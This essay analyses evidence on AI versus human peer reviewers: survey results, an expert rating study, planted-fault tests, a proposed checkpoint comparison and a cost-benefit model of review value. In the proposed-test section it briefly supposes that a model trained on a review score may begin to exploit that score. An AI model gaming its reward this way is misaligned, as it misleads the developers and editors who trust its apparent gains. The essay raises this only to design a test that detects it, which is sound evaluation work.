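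Many committee members thought AI and human reviewers noticed different things. Of those who rated AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

The survey is good evidence that many people found the reviews useful, but it is a weak test of which reviews were better. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews also never recommended rejection, and Goldberg and colleagues found that authors tend to give lower ratings to reviews that do.

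Another problem with the overall figures is that different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors filled in 29% of the questionnaires about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. If every author gave every review a 0 and every committee member gave every review a 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also analysed each group separately and found that authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The preference is therefore probably real, but the overall figures may misstate its size.

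### Experts rating one criticism at a time

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest expert evidence. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, covering the physical, biological and health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' official reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could open the supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web.

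A scientist from the relevant field decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2 and, for those rated above 0, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, had a significance of 2 and came with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

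| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers. The other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the top-rated humans, and all three clearly beat the lowest-rated ones. The top-rated reviewers are a hard standard because each was the best of up to three experts on a paper. They still led on correctness, with 7.7% of their criticisms wrong or unclear, compared with 13.8% of GPT-5.2's.

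The results differ when the scientists judge whole reviews. They said that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer 48.6% of the time, and the other two AI reviewers did so about 30% of the time. One possible reason is that the human reviews contained more criticisms, since Kim and colleagues limited AI reviewers to five per paper and used the human reviews as written. Over the whole study, GPT-5.2's criticisms earned 259 fully positive ratings out of 442 (59%), and the top-rated human reviewers' earned 544 out of 1,139 (48%), so the humans made about twice as many good points despite their lower rate.

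GPT-5.2's lead also rests mainly on significance, the criterion on which the experts agreed least. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they gave it the same significance rating 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. The AI reviewers had instructions to support every claim with quotations, which may explain some of their advantage on evidence. That format would also have made their criticisms easy to recognise, so the ratings were not truly blind.

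In their comments, the scientists most often faulted the AI reviewers for not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce its analysis, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to publish it. The AI reviewers also often called something missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper gives an equation for doing so. The scientists were more impressed by the checks of statistics and code. One admitted that they rarely read authors' code because it takes so long.

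About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 81.8% of those were correct. But AI reviewers repeated one another more often than people did. When two AI reviewers' criticisms were paired, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two people. A result in favour of one AI reviewer therefore doesn't justify using a panel of three.

All 82 papers had been published, so the study cannot show how well AI reviewers would help a journal reject bad ones. Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a model applies the experts' criteria. Newer models did not always score higher on it: GPT-5.4 scored 41.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 47.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5 were about equal. Increasing the limit from five criticisms to 15 raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6, so some of the apparent difference between models may come from how much they write.

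Neither Kim and colleagues nor Biswas and colleagues tested a model trained to maximise a review score. Their AI reviewers were general-purpose models with prompts and tools. The results show that AI can write criticisms that experts value, but not that training a model to maximise a score improves those criticisms.

### Planting faults in the reasoning

An expert rating shows whether a criticism is good, but not which faults the reviewer missed. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, therefore put faulty reasoning into 133 published AI papers. A language model identified each paper's main findings and the conclusions and results behind them, then edited the paper so that one of its claims was no longer supported. Sometimes it exaggerated a finding, for example by changing "beats certain rivals" to "outperforms all existing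 models". In other cases it added a result that no experiment supported, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion.

For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British. They then gave every version to 12 automatic reviewers, some using prompted models and others models fine-tuned on reviews. If the reviewers detected the faults, their reviews of the damaged papers should have contained more about soundness, a smaller share of positive comments and lower ratings. None of the 12 reacted significantly more to the faults than to the harmless edits on any of these measures.

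This result is worrying, but some reviews may still have mentioned a fault. The measures track the average change in a review, and the reviews changed a lot even after harmless edits. To check that their method could work, the researchers simulated an ideal reviewer that kept the content of its original review, added a comment about the fault and lowered the rating. The method easily detected these changes. A real reviewer that noticed the fault but also changed half its other comments would be much harder to detect.

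Some of the planted faults were also mild. Annotators judged that about 90% of the edits damaged a paper's soundness, but agreed only weakly with each other. No human reviewers took the test, so nobody knows how many of these faults people would have caught.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. Biswas and colleagues ran a different test on their GPT-5 system, using 783 errors that GPT-5.4 had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A judge decided whether each review explicitly identified the error:

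| Type of error | Single prompt | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the main claims) | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All errors | 42.9% | 63.9% |

This test shows that a newer system can find many planted errors, and that the way developers organise the reviewing matters a great deal. The system's stage for checking significance caught 53.3% of the errors of that type, but only 44.8% made it into the final review. The test does not show that newer models have solved the problem Dycke and Gurevych found, because the faults were different and it looked for a mention of the error instead of a change in the whole review. It also has no human comparison and doesn't penalise false criticisms.

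### A test that could settle the claim

To find out what training on a score achieved, a developer needs to compare human reviewers with three checkpoints of the model: one from before that training, one from the middle and the final one. The first checkpoint shows whether the model already had an advantage over people before the training. If the final model is no better than the original, the middle checkpoint can show whether training did nothing or helped until the model began to exploit the score.

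About 100 papers would be enough for a useful set of expert ratings. They should be newer than the model's training data and include both publishable and unpublishable papers. Three people and the three checkpoints review each paper. An assistant then splits the reviews into single criticisms, puts them in one plain format and shuffles them. Two experts who do not know the source rate each criticism for correctness, significance and evidence, and note which criticisms make the same point. At the end, they guess which criticisms came from a model, and the blinding has failed if they do much better than chance.

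This would take a lot of expert time, but not an unreasonable amount. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study needed about 4.3 hours to rate all the reviews of one paper, and most papers had a similar number of reviews. At that rate, two experts per paper would need about 860 hours in total.

The reviews also have to be the same length, since padding alone raised people's ratings at NeurIPS 2022. Asking every reviewer, human or model, for their five most important criticisms would be fairer than cutting every review off at the same word count, which would delete points at random. It would also test whether reviewers can set priorities. The experts should rate the full reviews too, because authors would receive those.

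A second set of papers should contain planted faults. Specialists put one serious fault, such as leaked test data, into each paper and keep the original version. The models review both versions, but each human reviewer sees only one version of a paper, since anybody who saw both would spot the change. The developer can then report how often each reviewer identifies the planted fault and how often they wrongly report it in the original.

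This part needs more papers. Suppose the original checkpoint catches 40% of the planted faults and the final one catches 50%, with 20% of all faults caught only by the final checkpoint and 10% only by the original. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level would require about 230 planted faults.

The developer should also score every review with a measure that it did not use in training or in choosing the final checkpoint, and that works differently from the training score. For example, if the reward came from a rubric, a second rubric might have the same gaps. GEM, which measures how much a review reveals about what another reviewer wrote, would be a better choice.

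The possible results support different claims:

| Result | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|
| The training score passes the human average, but the experts' ratings do not improve between the original and final checkpoints | A higher score, and nothing more |
| Experts prefer the final model's full reviews, but its five chosen criticisms are no better than before | Reviews that people like more, perhaps because they are longer |
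| Its five criticisms beat the human reviewers' five, and it catches more planted faults than they do without more false alarms | Better fault-finding, for these fields and kinds of fault |

A claim that the model can replace reviewers also needs to be tested on whole panels. The developer could compare the faults found by three people with those found by two people and the model, because the model might mostly find the same faults as the two people.

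### Twelve points or five

Even a perfect test may not produce a single winner. Suppose the final model makes twelve points about a paper, six of them sound, and a human reviewer makes five, four of them sound. The model makes more sound points, but only half of its points are sound, compared with 80% of the human's.

Let a sound point be worth b to the reader and an unsound one cost c. The model's review is then worth 6b − 6c and the human's 4b − c. The model's is better when 2b is greater than 5c, which means that an unsound point must cost less than 40% of what a sound one is worth. With b set at 5 and some invented costs:

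| Reader | Cost of an unsound point | Model's review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author improving a draft before submission | 0.5 | 27 | 19.5 |
| Author who must answer every point in writing | 2.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Editor who cannot check the points and may reject a good paper | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The author with a draft should choose the model, because they can dismiss a bad suggestion in minutes. The other two should choose the human reviewer. An editor could be right not to use the model even if a developer truthfully reports that it beats people at helping authors prepare a paper.

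Sound points also differ in value. If the human reviewer's four sound points include the leaked test data and the model's six are all minor, the editor needs the human review. But if two other reviewers have already reported those four points, the human review's only new point is the mistaken one, while the model's review might still contribute a new sound point.

In Kim and colleagues' study, humans wrote the longer reviews. By the same calculation, the top-rated human reviews were worth more than GPT-5.2's unless each criticism that fell short took away at least 70% of the value that a fully positive one added. So large a loss is unlikely for most authors, because many of the criticisms that fell short were correct but minor. An editor with little time might still prefer GPT-5.2's four or five criticisms.
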